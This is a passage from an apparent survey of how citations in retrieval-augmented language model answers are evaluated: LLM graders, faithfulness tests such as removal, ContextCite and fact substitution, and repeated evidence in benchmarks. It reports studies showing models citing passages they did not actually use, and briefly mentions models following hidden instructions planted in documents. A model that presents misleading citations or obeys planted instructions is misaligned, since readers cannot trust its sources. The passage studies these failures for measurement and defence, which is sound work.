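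Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed cases to another model, Llama-3.1-405B. For disagreements from the first condition, Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the extra human judge. An evaluator who used Llama to settle the disputes would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Ranking systems is easier than grading sentences

Averaging over many sentences cancels out some of a grader's mistakes. If a grader is too lenient with every system, its scores will be too high, but it may still rank the systems correctly. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

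For the judgments assessors made from scratch in 2024, tau between GPT-4o's ranking of the systems and the assessors' was 0.88 for citation precision and 0.89 for recall, so both rankings put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. For scores on individual answers, tau was only 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall. This fits Bohnet and colleagues' advice to use AutoAIS to compare systems but not to judge individual answers.

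The 2025 track had longer, multi-part questions and used an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the judge. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report the same pattern. The model's ranking of systems closely matched the assessors' ranking, but agreement varied much more on individual questions. They consider the model a reliable substitute for assessors when the aim is to rank systems.

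In the 2026 Rag4Reports challenge, teams submitted graders to rank report-writing systems from another TREC track. Tran and colleagues entered a small entailment model that checked only the first citation attached to each piece of text. It came first among the submitted graders, with a tau of 0.56 against the human ranking. The organizers' own grader reached 0.64, and ranking reports by length alone reached 0.22.

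The official ranking weighted citations heavily, which favored the entailment model. In earlier development tests, another of the team's graders used a checklist of the content a report should cover. Its tau was 0.67 against a ranking by content and −0.05 against a ranking by citation support. The reference rankings in those tests were mostly automatic, so the exact figures are uncertain, but using the checklist to choose a system with reliable citations would have worked no better than chance.

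TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 track with a submission deadline of October 14, compares graders across several TREC tasks. It measures how well a grader's ranking matches the official one and how often its labels match on individual reports.

### Validating a grader on new data

The practical advice in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* is to define the task, compare graders on a representative sample that people have labeled, and report the uncertainty and any excluded items. The mistakes described above suggest a more detailed procedure:

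1. Write down what counts as support, including how to treat partial support, arithmetic and background knowledge. Give the raters and the grader the same rules.
2. Sample statements from answers that the system actually produces, covering each type of question and document. If unsupported statements are rare, look for extra ones and record how many were added.
3. Have at least two people label each statement independently, using exactly the text the grader will see. Measure their agreement before they discuss the disputed cases and settle on a label.
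4. Split the sample by question. Use one half to choose the grader, its prompt and its cutoff, and the other half to test that choice.
5. Include a cheap baseline, such as word overlap. On LFQA, it would have exposed the MNLI model's failure immediately.
6. Report the share of supported statements that the grader passes and the share of unsupported ones that it catches, for each type of question. Report unscored items too.
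7. Run an LLM judge more than once to see how much its verdicts change, and repeat the validation after any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of document.

The number of unsupported statements in a sample often matters more than the sample's size. If a sample of 200 has 20 unsupported statements and the grader catches 16 of them, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 100 unsupported statements and the same catch rate, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%.

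A balanced test set can also make a grader's warnings look more reliable than they will be in use. Suppose a grader passes 90% of supported statements and catches 80% of unsupported ones. If 500 of 1,000 statements are unsupported, it flags 450, and 400 of those warnings (89%) are correct. If 100 are unsupported, it flags 170, and 80 of those warnings (47%) are correct.

In the second case, the grader passes 83% of the statements, although 90% are supported. An evaluator can correct for this with the error rates from the validation sample:

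true share supported = (share passed − u) / (s − u)

Here, s is the share of supported statements that the grader passes (0.9), and u is the share of unsupported ones that it wrongly passes (0.2). The formula gives (0.83 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.9. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and u. When comparing two systems, an evaluator should estimate both rates for each system separately, because a grader may be more lenient with one system's writing style than with the other's.

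## Did the model use the passage it cites?

Raters and automatic graders judge support by comparing an answer with the cited text, so they would reach the same verdict even if the model had never read that text. As in the Berlin example, the model may have answered from memory and then cited a document that supported the answer. To find out whether a model relied on a passage, researchers have to change what the model reads and see how its answer changes, or examine its internal computations as it writes.

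### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, tested how Command-R+ chooses its citations. Command-R+ is a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model names Carl Weathers and cites passages 1 and 2.
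2. Add the cited phrase, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a document that doesn't support the answer, such as a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. Ask again with the altered document among the sources.
4. If the answer repeats the phrase, check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

In this example it did, alongside the two original passages. The table gives the results for three kinds of altered document.

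| Altered document | Answers repeating the phrase | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is the share of altered documents that Command-R+ cited in the condition where it did worst. Most of those documents didn't support the answer, so a good support check would catch the citations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) misreports the figure as the share of citations in current systems that models pick to fit an answer they already have. The experiment is good evidence that Command-R+ often cites by matching words, but it doesn't measure how often a correct citation points to a passage the model didn't use.

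A follow-up test shows that such experiments are noisy. When the model saw only the altered document, it produced the phrase again in 14–21% of cases. When it saw only the documents it had originally cited, it did so in 30–43%, which is surprisingly low if those documents were the source of the answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that some of the original citations may have been unfaithful, and that generated text is unstable. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of reliance. The study also covers only one model and one set of questions, and it assumes that adding a document doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

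### Removing the passage, or keeping only the passage

A more direct test removes the cited passage. If the model would no longer give the answer, the passage was necessary. ALCE also removes citations, but it asks whether the remaining ones support the statement, and here the question is whether the model would still write it. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the effect of a passage as a difference between two probabilities:

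effect = Pr(claim | passage present) − Pr(claim | passage removed)

The opposite test keeps the cited passage and removes everything else. If the model still gives the same answer, the passage was sufficient. The invented probabilities below compare the date of the bridge's reopening with a fact that any LLM has seen in training.

| What the model reads | Probability of "May 2019" | Probability of "Berlin" |
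|---|---|---|
| All sources | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| All except the cited passage | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Only the cited passage | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Removing the cited passage lowers the probability of "May 2019", the answer to the bridge question, by 0.85, so the model needed the passage. For "Berlin", the drop is only 0.01. The model still gives both answers when it reads only the cited passage, but it also gives "Berlin" when it reads nothing. A sufficiency test therefore needs the last row, where the model reads nothing, as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the passage alone raises the probability of "May 2019" by 0.83 and that of "Berlin" by 0.01.

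Evaluators can run these tests by generating a new answer each time, or by keeping the original answer and calculating how likely the model is to write it under each condition. The calculation avoids the noise of regenerated text, but it requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

Removing text can also damage what remains. Removing sentence 3, for example, may make it unclear what "It" in sentence 4 refers to. And if another passage repeats a fact, removing one copy may change nothing.

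### Fitting a simple model to many removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many random combinations of sentences instead of one passage. Their method gives each sentence a score for its effect on a statement in the answer:

1. Split the source into sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence at random, with equal probability.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would write the original statement from what remains.
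4. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit a linear formula that predicts the results.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here, v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, w is that sentence's score, and b is the value when the model sees no sentences. The left side, called the logit, has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a sum better than a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1.

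Suppose a source contains only sentences 3, 4 and 6 of the bridge text, and the statement is that Harrow Bridge reopened in May 2019. Four random removals might give these results:

| Sentence 3 (name) | Sentence 4 (date) | Sentence 6 (traffic) | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | 0.953 | 3 |
| Absent | Present | Absent | 0.731 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | Present | 0.119 | −2 |
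| Absent | Absent | Present | 0.018 | −4 |

The first and third rows differ only in sentence 4, so its score is the difference between their logits, 3 − (−2) = 5. When sentence 4 is the only one present, the logit is 1, so b is 1 − 5 = −4. The logit is also −4 when only sentence 6 is present, so sentence 6 scores 0. Sentence 3 must then score 2 for the first row to total 3. The date in sentence 4 therefore contributes most to the answer, the name in sentence 3 contributes less, and the traffic in sentence 6 contributes nothing.

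With four unknowns and four results, the scores fit the results exactly. A real source may have 98 sentences but be tested with only 32 removals, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use Lasso, a fitting method that pushes weak scores to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the statement depends on, and only slowly with the length of the source.

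In tests on questions and news summaries, the scores predicted the effects of new removals at least as well as the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but one set of removals can be reused for every statement in the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate single removals with less computation, such as using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins matched the original model's results less well.

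Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe cases where the scores mislead. Suppose an answer says, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The model can work out the age from its own previous sentence, so the scores may not link the age to any source, even though it ultimately came from one. The linear formula can also fit badly. An evaluator can detect this by leaving a few removals out of the fit and comparing the formula's predictions with their actual results.

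### Changing a fact and asking again

Removing a passage can't easily show whether the model used it if the model already knew what the passage states. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) changes a number in the sources instead. In the bridge example, this would mean replacing 2019 with another year everywhere it appears and repeating the question. The model followed the source if it gives the new year, and answered from memory if it still gives 2019.

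In one of their cases, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The model gave the correct date, 1977, but cited three of those passages.

They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, mainly on factual questions. The table gives the results for the four largest.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Source claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
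| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

For the two smallest Qwen models, 1.2% and 6.5% of claims came from memory. The larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the source passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in telling where a claim came from.

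The rates depend heavily on how far the dates are moved. The main test moved them by 18 to 40 years. With changes of 2 to 5 years, the share of answers from memory fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With changes of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The small changes are probably the fairest test, because a model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and disbelieved it rather than ignored it.

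Leftover clues can also distort the result. The researchers at first changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true value in the title. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test's results may be harder to interpret for larger models. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the altered value but also gave the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the source. Three annotators checked 120 items from this model, and their majority verdict matched the automatic labels 83% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the source while objecting to it.

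These are small, older models, and the test covers only claims with a number that also appears in the sources. The rates for the strongest current models could be higher or lower. Developers can measure them, even for closed models, because the test requires only control over the sources and a second answer.

### Knowing a fact and using a passage

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether other methods could distinguish memory claims from source claims. They report AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

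| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without sources | 0.79 |
| Similar comparisons over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Necessity | 0.59 |
| Entailment model | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which was run on only one model, also scored 0.51. This means the effect of removing text, which ContextCite is built to predict, is a poor guide to whether the model would follow the passage over its memory. ContextCite may still predict that effect well.

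Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any sources for 220 claims, yet it still followed the altered source for 191 of them. For many of those claims, removing the passage would barely lower the probability of the answer, because the model could answer from memory. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the passage, although a large drop is good evidence that it did.

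The entailment checker's score of 0.51 in Abbas and colleagues' experiment mostly shows that small entailment models fail to detect a changed date. The checker compared claims with the altered passages, which no longer contained the remembered value, so an accurate checker should have rejected claims the model made from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, but this is true only of ordinary sources, not of the altered passages they used.

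Even the best method isn't accurate enough yet to be used for warning labels. At most 45% of the claims it flagged came from the model's memory, so more than half of the warnings would be wrong.

### Reading attention and activations

Some methods look for evidence inside the model. As an LLM writes each token, attention weights control how much information it draws from each earlier token. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) use these weights to highlight the source of a selected phrase. For each token in the phrase, they average the weights in one middle layer and keep the two source tokens with the highest values. They then combine the results for the whole phrase and drop isolated tokens. A fuller version also includes grammatically related words, so a search for the source of "12 million dollars" would also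 include "repairs".

This version chose the right passage more often than a prompted GPT-4. But the main test compares its choices with passages human annotators marked, so it measures how well attention finds supporting passages. For closed models, the researchers take the attention weights from a different, open model. The resulting citation can be useful, but it isn't evidence of what the closed model used.

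Attention can improve ordinary citations in the same way. In *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025), attention-based citation did at least 10% better on average than citations the model wrote itself, on datasets outside the paper's main benchmark. Attention is less dependable as a measure of influence. In the *ContextCite* experiments, it came close to the results from random removals on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

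In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) label each document with a short code and train the model to raise the right code's score as it writes each token, without printing the code. Adding up these scores gives a citation with little extra computing. A removal or substitution test is still needed to confirm that the document influenced the answer, although the researchers describe the scores as capturing a document's causal effect.

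Activation patching does intervene in the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* used it on Llama-3.1-8B, running each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers copied the output of one internal component from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

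If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the copy, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means that component accounts for half of the difference.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. A 20% boost to the components that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. However, the study covers one small model and mostly single documents. It also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it can't show how much the two processes overlap.

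### Testing highlights when the source is known

To test a method for showing which text a model used, researchers need cases where they already know which text it used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) creates these cases with passages that contain false statements. A model may have learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but the passage puts it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", the answer came from the passage. The researchers also use irrelevant passages, a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, and pairs of passages that give different false answers, such as Ankara and Calgary.

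They then check whether the highlight favors the passage the model used, whether someone could predict from the highlight which source the model used, and how highly the highlight ranks the answer word. The last measure averages 1/rank across cases. If the word ranks first in one case and fourth in another, the score is (1 + 1/4) / 2, or 0.625.

One study tested four ways to identify the source text an answer relied on, using five models and four datasets. The methods were removing single tokens, following gradients (how sensitive the answer is to each token), reading attention from one influential part of the last layer, and reading attention from parts known to steer the use of sources. The last method did best overall, and gradients were of little use. All four became less accurate as the text got longer. When there were two passages, token removal and gradients tended to favor the later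 one, while the attention methods tended to favor the earlier one. A method may therefore highlight a passage partly because of its position in the prompt.

### Who needs to know about reliance?

Buchmann and Gurevych argue that citations exist so that people can verify answers, and that a model should cite the relevant document even if it could state the fact without it. Wallat and colleagues disagree, arguing that a claim from memory should have no citation or should name "model memory" as its source. In fields such as law and medicine, they say, readers may struggle to check complex documents and need to know that a credible source shaped the answer.

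The first view is more convincing when the reader reads the cited passage, because withholding a citation that supports the claim would only make checking harder. The model's reliance on the passage offers limited protection to readers who don't read it, because a model can use a good source and misread it. Labeling claims that the model made from memory might still help, but the labels would have to be much more accurate than current detection methods allow.

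Reliance matters more to the people who build or audit a system. Suppose the bridge answer gives the cost as 6 million dollars because the model misread the sentence about a grant covering half. A support check would find no evidence for that figure, but removal scores could show a developer that the mistake began with the grant sentence. Removal scores can also expose hidden instructions in a document. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

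An auditor may need to know whether a decision depended on the rule it cites. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant that cites paragraph 7 of a regulation. Under the paper's criterion, the citation is acceptable only if removing that paragraph changes the decision. Whether a model relies on the cited passage also matters when documents change. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that answers from memory may still give the period as 30 days, even though its citations passed every support check before the change.

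| Measure | What it tests | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision and recall | Whether the cited text supports the claim | Helping readers verify answers |
| Necessity | Whether the answer depends on one passage | Auditing a decision |
| Sufficiency, compared with no source | Whether one passage is enough to produce the answer | Finding the smallest useful source |
| ContextCite scores | Which sentences make the answer more likely | Tracing errors and planted instructions |
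| Changed facts | Whether the answer follows an edited source | Testing systems whose documents change |
| Planted phrases | Whether the model cites by matching words | Debugging the choice of citations |
| Attention weights | Which text the model drew on most while writing | Finding likely evidence cheaply |
| Activation patching | Which internal components affect citing | Studying how citation works |

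## What if the same fact appears in several places?

Most benchmarks that score highlights or citations count only one location as correct for each fact. In the bridge example, the annotators marked sentences 3, 4 and 7 and left out sentence 9, which repeats the cost. If a system cites sentences 3, 4 and 9, a reader can verify the whole answer, but precision and recall are both 2/3 because sentence 9 isn't in the reference evidence and sentence 7 isn't cited. A system that cites sentences 3, 4 and 8 gets the same scores, even though sentence 8, about the grant, doesn't give the cost.

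In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same fact appears in several places in long documents with charts and tables. One of their questions asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The reference evidence is a chart on page 7 that shows 92%. The same figure appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34, but a system that cites page 34 loses points.

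### Scoring against a set of equivalent evidence

To correct the scores, an evaluator lists the facts that an answer needs and finds every place that establishes each one. For a fact u, these places form the equivalent evidence set:

E(u) = reference locations of u + exact copies of u

Yuan and colleagues separate exact copies from three other kinds of text:

- **Exact copy:** It gives the same value for the same thing, though the wording may differ ("92%" and "fully 92%").
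- **Loose copy:** It supports the same conclusion with less precision or a different scope, such as "about a third" for 33%.
- **Joint evidence:** Several passages establish the fact only when read together, as sentences 3 and 4 do for the date Harrow Bridge reopened.
- **Contextual evidence:** Annotators included it in the reference evidence, but it states no fact the answer needs. A table caption is an example.

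The set includes only exact copies of the fact. If the bridge source also gave the repair cost as "over ten million dollars", that sentence would be a loose copy and would be left out, because it is too imprecise to confirm the figure of 12 million.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count the bridge's name as a separate fact. The sets are then {3} for the name, {4} for the date and {7, 9} for the cost. Precision becomes the share of cited sentences that belong to any set, and recall becomes the share of facts with at least one cited sentence.

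| Cited sentences | Precision, one location | Recall, one location | Precision, sets | Recall, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 9 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 3, 4 and 8 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| 7 and 9 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/2 | 1/3 |

The system that cites sentences 3, 4 and 9 now scores 1.0 on both measures, while the one that cites the grant stays at 2/3. Citing the cost twice no longer lowers precision, but it can't make up for a missing name or date.

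### How common are copies?

Yuan and colleagues annotated 420 questions from two benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc has questions about long PDFs and lists the pages that contain the evidence. MMDocRAG gives a model 15 candidate quotations, some of them images, for each question and scores which ones it cites.

In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the reference evidence. Just over half of those questions had a copy in a different form, usually a sentence that restated a chart. In MMDocRAG, 28% of the questions had a candidate outside the reference evidence that could establish a needed fact by itself.

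Repeated facts affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements, but only 1 of 24 about tutorials and workshop slides.

Claude, an LLM, made all of these annotations. Two people then reviewed 60 of the questions without seeing its labels. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.93) and confirmed exact copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had found them. Both also found copies in 4 of the 30 questions that Claude had labeled as having none. Correcting for such misses would raise the rates to 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG, but the correction depends on only 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had labeled as having no copies. An earlier sample of 60 MMLongBench-Doc questions, which Claude annotated before the researchers had settled the rules, had a rate of 43%. The true rates are uncertain, but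 probably higher than the main figures.

### Effects on search and citation scores

Yuan and colleagues tested four retrievers on the 46 MMLongBench-Doc questions whose evidence has an exact copy on another page. The table shows how often the top-ranked page contained the evidence. BM25 matches words, E5 compares text embeddings, and the other two compare images of the pages.

| Retriever | Reference pages only | Equivalent sets | Difference (points) |
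|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6% | 43.5% | 23.9 |
| E5 | 19.6% | 39.1% | 19.6 |
| ColPali | 37.0% | 54.3% | 17.4 |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5% | 56.5% | 13.0 |

For questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, BM25 found the evidence more than twice as often as the usual score indicates. Over all 208 questions with locatable evidence, the difference was only 3 to 5 points, because the evidence for most questions had no copy on another page.

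The researchers also rescored the MMDocRAG citations of 91 systems. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11.4% of pairs changed order in the ranking. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th.

Most of this change came from recall. In 46% of the questions, MMDocRAG's reference quotations repeated one another, so a system had to cite the same fact more than once to get full recall. The bridge example would have the same problem if the annotators had marked both sentence 7 and sentence 9 and penalized a system for citing only one. The old scoring therefore favored the longer lists from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited an average of 4.7 quotations per question, over those from the trained Qwen2.5 models, which cited 1.5 to 2.

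The share of reversals depends on who decides what counts as a copy. When two small open models made those decisions instead of Claude, 2.9% and 8.6% of pairs were reversed. The two reviewers both accepted only 74% of the matches Claude had called exact in the MMDocRAG questions they checked. Applying their corrections left about 10% of pairs reversed, but the 170 questions they didn't check kept Claude's labels.

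### Removing one copy and removing all of them

Repeated facts also complicate removal tests. If removing sentence 7 doesn't change the bridge answer, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model answered from memory, when it could have read the cost in sentence 9.

Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the needed fact. They first covered the reference evidence, then every copy they had annotated. The table includes questions that each model answered correctly when nothing was covered.

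| Model | Still correct without the reference evidence | Still correct without any known copy | Correct after the first removal, wrong after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 56% |

The last column shows how often the usual test would miss that the answer depended on the document, based on only 25 to 32 answers per model. The researchers' check that covering the evidence hid it failed for InternVL3-8B and GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly because the fact was still visible elsewhere. An answer that survives because the fact is still visible survives both removals, so this problem makes the rates in the last column too low.

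Removing every copy still can't show which one the model used. If the answer about the bridge omits the cost only when sentences 7 and 9 are both removed, the model could have used either. ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. The reference text scored about a third as high in questions where a copy was present as in questions without one.

The same weakness can affect which questions a benchmark includes. In DocAttriBench, the reference evidence is the part of a page that most affects the answer when covered. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, the benchmark retained 68% of those without a second copy of the fact but only 37% of those with one. A benchmark built this way may therefore contain few of the questions on which removal tests are least reliable.

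### FEVER's alternative evidence sets

Fact-checking researchers adopted a version of the set-based approach years earlier. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people check 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and record the sentences that settled each one. A claim can have several evidence sets, each sufficient on its own. For the bridge answer, the sets would be {3, 4, 7} and {3, 4, 9}. A system earns credit for a supported or refuted claim if it gives the right label and its evidence includes at least one complete set.

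Sentences 3, 4 and 9 together pass this test, but sentences 3 and 4 alone fail. The entire source also passes, because extra evidence doesn't affect the score. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which the second-placed team had an evidence precision of 22% and a recall of 83%, while the fourth-placed team had a precision of 92% and a recall of 50%. The second-placed team also labeled more claims correctly, so evidence alone doesn't explain the ranking, but its many unneeded sentences didn't lower its score.

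A later dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), leaves precision out of its main score. Its developers expected annotators to have missed some valid evidence, so precision would penalize systems for finding it. Instead, they limit how much evidence a system can submit.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) evaluates citations in answers to questions about scientific papers. For full credit, a system must cite at least one of the listed alternatives from each required section. Covering two of three sections earns 0.667. The paper reports precision separately so that over-citing remains visible.

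Alternative evidence sets help only if annotators find them. For a sample of FEVER claims, experts with no suggested time limit searched Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found only 72% of this evidence, although 95% of what they marked was right. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films. After the FEVER competition, volunteers and organizers checked evidence that the teams' systems returned for 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets. They chose claims that many systems got wrong, so the rate of missing evidence across the whole dataset is probably lower.

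### Unjudged passages in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines call the same problem incomplete relevance judgments. Nobody can read a whole collection for every query, so they often use pooling, in which people judge only the top results from one or more search systems (*LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, 2024). The usual scores treat everything else as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding a good passage outside the pool.

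The damage depends on which passages people happen to judge. In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) tried to find every relevant passage for 1,196 queries. They then kept just one relevant passage per query and compared the resulting ranking of 12 search systems with the ranking based on all the passages they had found.

| How they chose the one passage | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
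|---|---|
| At random | 3.2% |
| Shortest | 15.1% |
| Found first by one of the search systems | 19.2% |
| Longest | 22.8% |

Random omissions did little harm because they affected all the systems in much the same way. But annotators of long documents are unlikely to omit passages at random. If they usually mark the chart and skip the sentence that restates it, a system that tends to cite text will repeatedly lose points.

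Annotators can miss most of the relevant passages. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) relabeled parts of two search benchmarks and found 29,824 relevant passages that the original annotators hadn't marked, compared with 6,976 that they had. Two LLM agents debated each passage from opposite starting positions, and a person decided only if the agents still disagreed after two rounds.

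Repetition also varies by field. Cho and Lee (2026) estimated in *RARE* that 63% of facts in a collection of financial reports appear in more than one passage, compared with 50% for patents, 25% for US law and 1.4% for Wikipedia. The financial reports came from only six technology companies over two years, which probably raised that figure. Still, a benchmark based on Wikipedia can make the problem look much smaller than it is in a company's own files.

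### When the reference evidence is wrong

Some reference evidence is incorrect. Yuan and colleagues found that the evidence listed the wrong pages for 12 of the 220 MMLongBench-Doc questions they examined. Some annotators had copied the printed page number instead of the page's position in the PDF, some were off by one page, and some had listed pages that didn't contain the fact.

Zhang's *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected 106 of that benchmark's 1,082 entries, including the evidence pages of 27. Ten questions came with the wrong document, so no system could have answered them. Zhang mainly checked confident answers from one system that had been marked wrong, so these counts don't give an overall error rate. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) describes a separate review that removed 16 entries and changed 251, partly because it also reworded vague questions.

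Adding copies to the reference evidence doesn't catch everything. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to search whole documents for repeated evidence and added 505 pages to the reference evidence for 2,058 questions. They then collected 2,468 citations that were labelled wrong because they pointed to other pages. Human annotators found that 450 of the cited pages did support their claims. More may do so, because the annotators reviewed only the 914 citations where an automatic checker had disagreed with the label, plus a small sample of the rest.

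Qian and colleagues report that such errors in the labels can reverse which of two methods ranks higher. With the uncorrected labels, a checker that used only the text of each page appeared to beat one that also used the page image.

### Is it worth finding every copy?

Finding every copy of a fact in a large collection is impractical. Rassin and colleagues calculate that judging every passage for every query in MS MARCO, a popular search benchmark, would take about 8.8 trillion judgments. Some comparisons between systems don't need every copy. When two systems differed greatly, finding about 20% of the relevant passages was enough to rank roughly 90% of pairs correctly. When the difference wasn't statistically significant, almost all of the relevant passages were needed.

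The easiest step is to open each listed page and confirm that it contains the fact. In Yuan and colleagues' retrieval test, replacing the benchmark's page lists with verified ones raised scores by 5 to 10 points over all questions, more than adding copies did for most retrievers. They attribute the gain to errors in the original lists, but they found wrong pages for only 12 of the 208 questions, and a 10-point gain is about 21 questions. Part of the gain probably came from no longer requiring every listed page when one was enough.

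The next step is to review citations that fall outside the reference evidence, as the FEVER organizers did. An evaluator can start with those that many systems share. Among the quotations outside the reference evidence in MMDocRAG, 30% of those cited by at least half of the systems were valid, compared with 0.4% of those cited by fewer than a quarter. The evaluator has to repeat this review for each new system, or the new system will lose points for citing copies that nobody has checked.

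Reviewers also need to know whether to count duplicate evidence as missing. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, reviewers checked whether the reference evidence was complete, using separate labels for indispensable pages and pages that only duplicated evidence already listed. Only the indispensable pages counted as omissions, and those were rare. This is a sensible test of whether the listed pages are enough to answer the question, but a benchmark can pass it and still penalize a system for citing a duplicate.

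Removal tests need a more thorough search, because a copy that no system cited can still supply the answer. Yuan and colleagues tried to automate this search. A model wrote down the fact in the marked text, software looked for passages that might repeat it, and the model checked each candidate. This found only 55% of the pages with copies, but covering what it found closed 78% of the gap between removing the reference evidence and removing every annotated copy. Covering every block of text that contained the key number or phrase removed the answer at least as often, but it hid three times as much of the page, including many passages where the same number meant something else.

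## How often do citations in current systems hold up?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that cited sources support from 24% to 89% of the claims they are cited for. The studies cover different systems and count support in different ways. Published figures for Google's AI Overviews alone range from 47% to 89%.

### Working links and unsupported claims

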